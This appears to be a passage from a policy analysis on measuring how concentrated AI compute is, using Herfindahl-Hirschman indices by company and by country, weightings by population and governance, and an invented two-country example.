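All three figures are far above the ownership index by company, which is 1,260 to 1,350. The gap is a matter of arithmetic. Let *S*<sub>g</sub> be country *g*'s share of the world's compute, as a fraction, and suppose a company holds a fraction *t*ᵢ of that country's compute. The company's share of the world total is *S*<sub>g</sub>*t*ᵢ, and its square is *S*<sub>g</sub>²*t*ᵢ². Adding up the squares within each country and then across countries gives

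$$H = \sum_g S_g^2 H_g$$

where *H*<sub>g</sub> is the provider index inside country *g*. No *H*<sub>g</sub> can exceed 10,000, so the index by company can never be higher than the index by country, as long as each company belongs to only one country.

American owners account for nearly all of the world index. The eight of them hold 78.5% of the compute, and the index among them is about 2,040, equivalent to roughly five companies of equal size. Under the formula, they contribute 0.785² × 2,040, or about 1,260 points, to the world index (own calculation). Owners from all other countries combined add less than 100 points.

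The formula is easy to misuse when compute is counted by the country where it is located, because a company can have data centres in several countries. In this invented example, country A has 80% of the world's compute and country B has 20%.

| Company | Share of A's compute | Share of B's compute | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 60% | 40 + 12 = 52% |
| Y | 50% | – | 40% |
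| Z | – | 40% | 8% |
| HHI | 5,000 | 5,200 | 4,368 |

The decomposition gives 0.8² × 5,000 + 0.2² × 5,200 = 3,408. This is 960 points too low because it treats X's fleets in A and B as two separate companies with 40% and 12% of the world's compute. Joining them adds 2 × 40 × 12 = 960 points, as a merger would. The general correction is to add 2*ab* for every pair of fleets that one company has in different countries, where *a* and *b* are the fleets' percentage shares of the world's compute.

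Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate in dozens of countries, so an analyst who combined published national indices this way could make the world look much less concentrated than it is. Assigning each company's whole fleet to its home country avoids the problem. Counting X twice can occasionally be right, though. If each government could seize the data centres on its territory, X might not be able to use its two fleets together, and a study of that danger should treat them separately.

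### Weighting countries by population

The Internet Society measures concentration among website technology providers and also assigns each provider to a legal jurisdiction, because a market can be spread evenly among providers that are all subject to one government. Its *Market Concentration* gives web hosting an HHI of 278 across all the websites it covers, equivalent to 36 providers of equal size. If all 36 were American, the index by country would be 10,000.

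When a provider's jurisdiction is unclear, the Internet Society assigns it to both candidates. GlobalSign, for example, counts for both Belgium, where it has its headquarters, and Japan, because its parent company is Japanese. This is a sensible way to record legal reach, but it would distort an HHI. Suppose one country's companies have 70% of the compute, another's have 10%, and a company with the remaining 20% is assigned to both. The countries then have 90% and 30%, and the sum of the squares is 9,000. This is higher than the result of assigning the company to either country alone, which would be 8,200 for the first and 5,800 for the second (own calculations).

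The Internet Society also adjusts each country's market share for its number of internet users, since nobody would expect Vanuatu, with 300,000 people, to supply as much as the United States. It then calculates a Gini coefficient from the adjusted shares, a reasonable choice because they no longer add up to 100%.

A similar adjustment for compute would widen the gap between the two countries with the most compute. The United States has received about 7 times as much AI compute as China in total, but about 30 times as much per person (own calculation, using populations of 340 million and 1.41 billion). The per-person figure is useful for studying how fairly the world shares access to AI. It is a poor guide to which country could train the larger model, because the compute a training run needs does not depend on the country's population.

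### Weighting countries by governance

The European Commission's assessments of critical raw materials, such as cobalt and rare earths, use an HHI of producing countries in which poor governance raises a country's contribution. The core of the formula is

$$H_W = \sum_c S_c^2\, g_c$$

where *S*<sub>c</sub> is country *c*'s share of supply and *g*<sub>c</sub> is a score based on the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, rescaled so that worse governance gives a higher number. The Commission also adjusts for trade restrictions, and later steps account for imports, recycling and substitutes. The reasoning is that a mineral from one unstable country is a greater supply risk than the same amount from one stable country.

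A compute index could copy the formula, but its results would depend on who set the scores. Suppose country A has 70% of the compute that a region relies on and country B has 30%.

| Who sets the scores (own calculations) | Score for A | Score for B | A's points | B's points | Weighted index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1 | 4,900 | 900 | 5,800 |
| An ally of A | 1 | 4 | 4,900 | 3,600 | 8,500 |
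| An ally of B | 4 | 1 | 19,600 | 900 | 20,500 |

The two allies agree on every fact about the chips, but one index is more than twice the other. The weighted version is also harder to read than an ordinary HHI, because it is not capped at 10,000 and dividing 10,000 by it no longer gives a number of countries.

The Commission can defend its weights for minerals because it is assessing risks to one buyer, the EU, and it takes the scores from an outside body. Neither defence works well for a world index of compute. If the American government, the Chinese government or the Commission chose the weights, it would be scoring its own jurisdiction or its rivals. China isn't a member of the OECD, which might otherwise seem more neutral.

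Two credible assessments of a country can differ widely, as Singapore's do. The World Bank's indicators have long placed its government among the most effective in the world. Yet Garekar (2026), in *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*, reports that the United States recently put Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia on a list of countries with a "higher-than-normal" risk of chips being diverted to China. As the article's title suggests, a senior American official praised Singapore's data centres at about the same time. According to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, Singapore's government replied that it was a trusted hub with a strong rule of law.

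The scores measure different things. A government can be honest and efficient while private companies on its territory resell chips. A well-governed state can also cut off foreign customers. American export controls, for example, can deny a company in Shanghai access to American chips, regardless of the quality of American courts.

American policy can also change what a location is worth to a user. Epoch AI notes in its study of smuggling that Chinese customers could generally rent compute outside China without breaking American export controls. In November 2026 the United States moved to tighten its chip restrictions on the same four countries, and CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the aim as closing a loophole that Chinese firms used. A governance score updated once a year would not reflect such a change in time. A better approach is to publish the unweighted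 country shares and let each government apply its own weights, with the scores visible.

### Two invented countries

Norland and Sudland are invented countries that want to know how secure their access to AI compute is. Norland has four providers, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The three largest are branches of companies from one foreign country, and the smallest is domestic. Sudland has only one provider, which is domestic.

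| | Norland | Sudland |
|---|---|---|
| Compute on its territory (H100-equivalents) | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Provider HHI | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that foreign companies control | 90% | 0% |
| Compute that domestic companies control (own calculation) | 100,000 | 50,000 |

Norland has more computing capacity and a lower provider index, while Sudland looks better on foreign control. But Norland's smallest provider alone has twice as much compute as all of Sudland (last row), which complicates Sudland's advantage.

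| Figure | A conclusion it permits | A conclusion it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Norland's territory hosts 20 times as much compute, so its power grid and its regulators have far more to deal with | Norland's own researchers can use 20 times as much |
| Provider index | Customers in Sudland who want to rent locally have only one company to turn to | Sudland should break up its provider |
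| Foreign-controlled share | One foreign government has a legal claim on companies with 90% of Norland's compute | That government controls the compute, or Sudland has more compute of its own |

Splitting Sudland's provider in two would lower its index from 10,000 to 5,000, but each half would have only 25,000 H100-equivalents, which could rule out projects the whole fleet could handle. Renting from abroad might give customers more choice at less cost, but the index wouldn't reflect it.

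Norland's index of 3,000 has the opposite weakness. It treats the three foreign branches as independent, which is correct if the worry is high prices. If the worry is an order from their home government, they are effectively one holder with 90%, and the index by owner's country is 90² + 10² = 8,200 (own calculation). Norland could lower that figure by buying the foreign provider that holds 20%. This would reduce the foreign-controlled share to 70% and the index by owner's country to 5,800, without changing the capacity or the provider index.

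Neither country's figures would show that the two share a chip supplier. If both buy from one American designer, the United States could stop new deliveries to Sudland as easily as to Norland.
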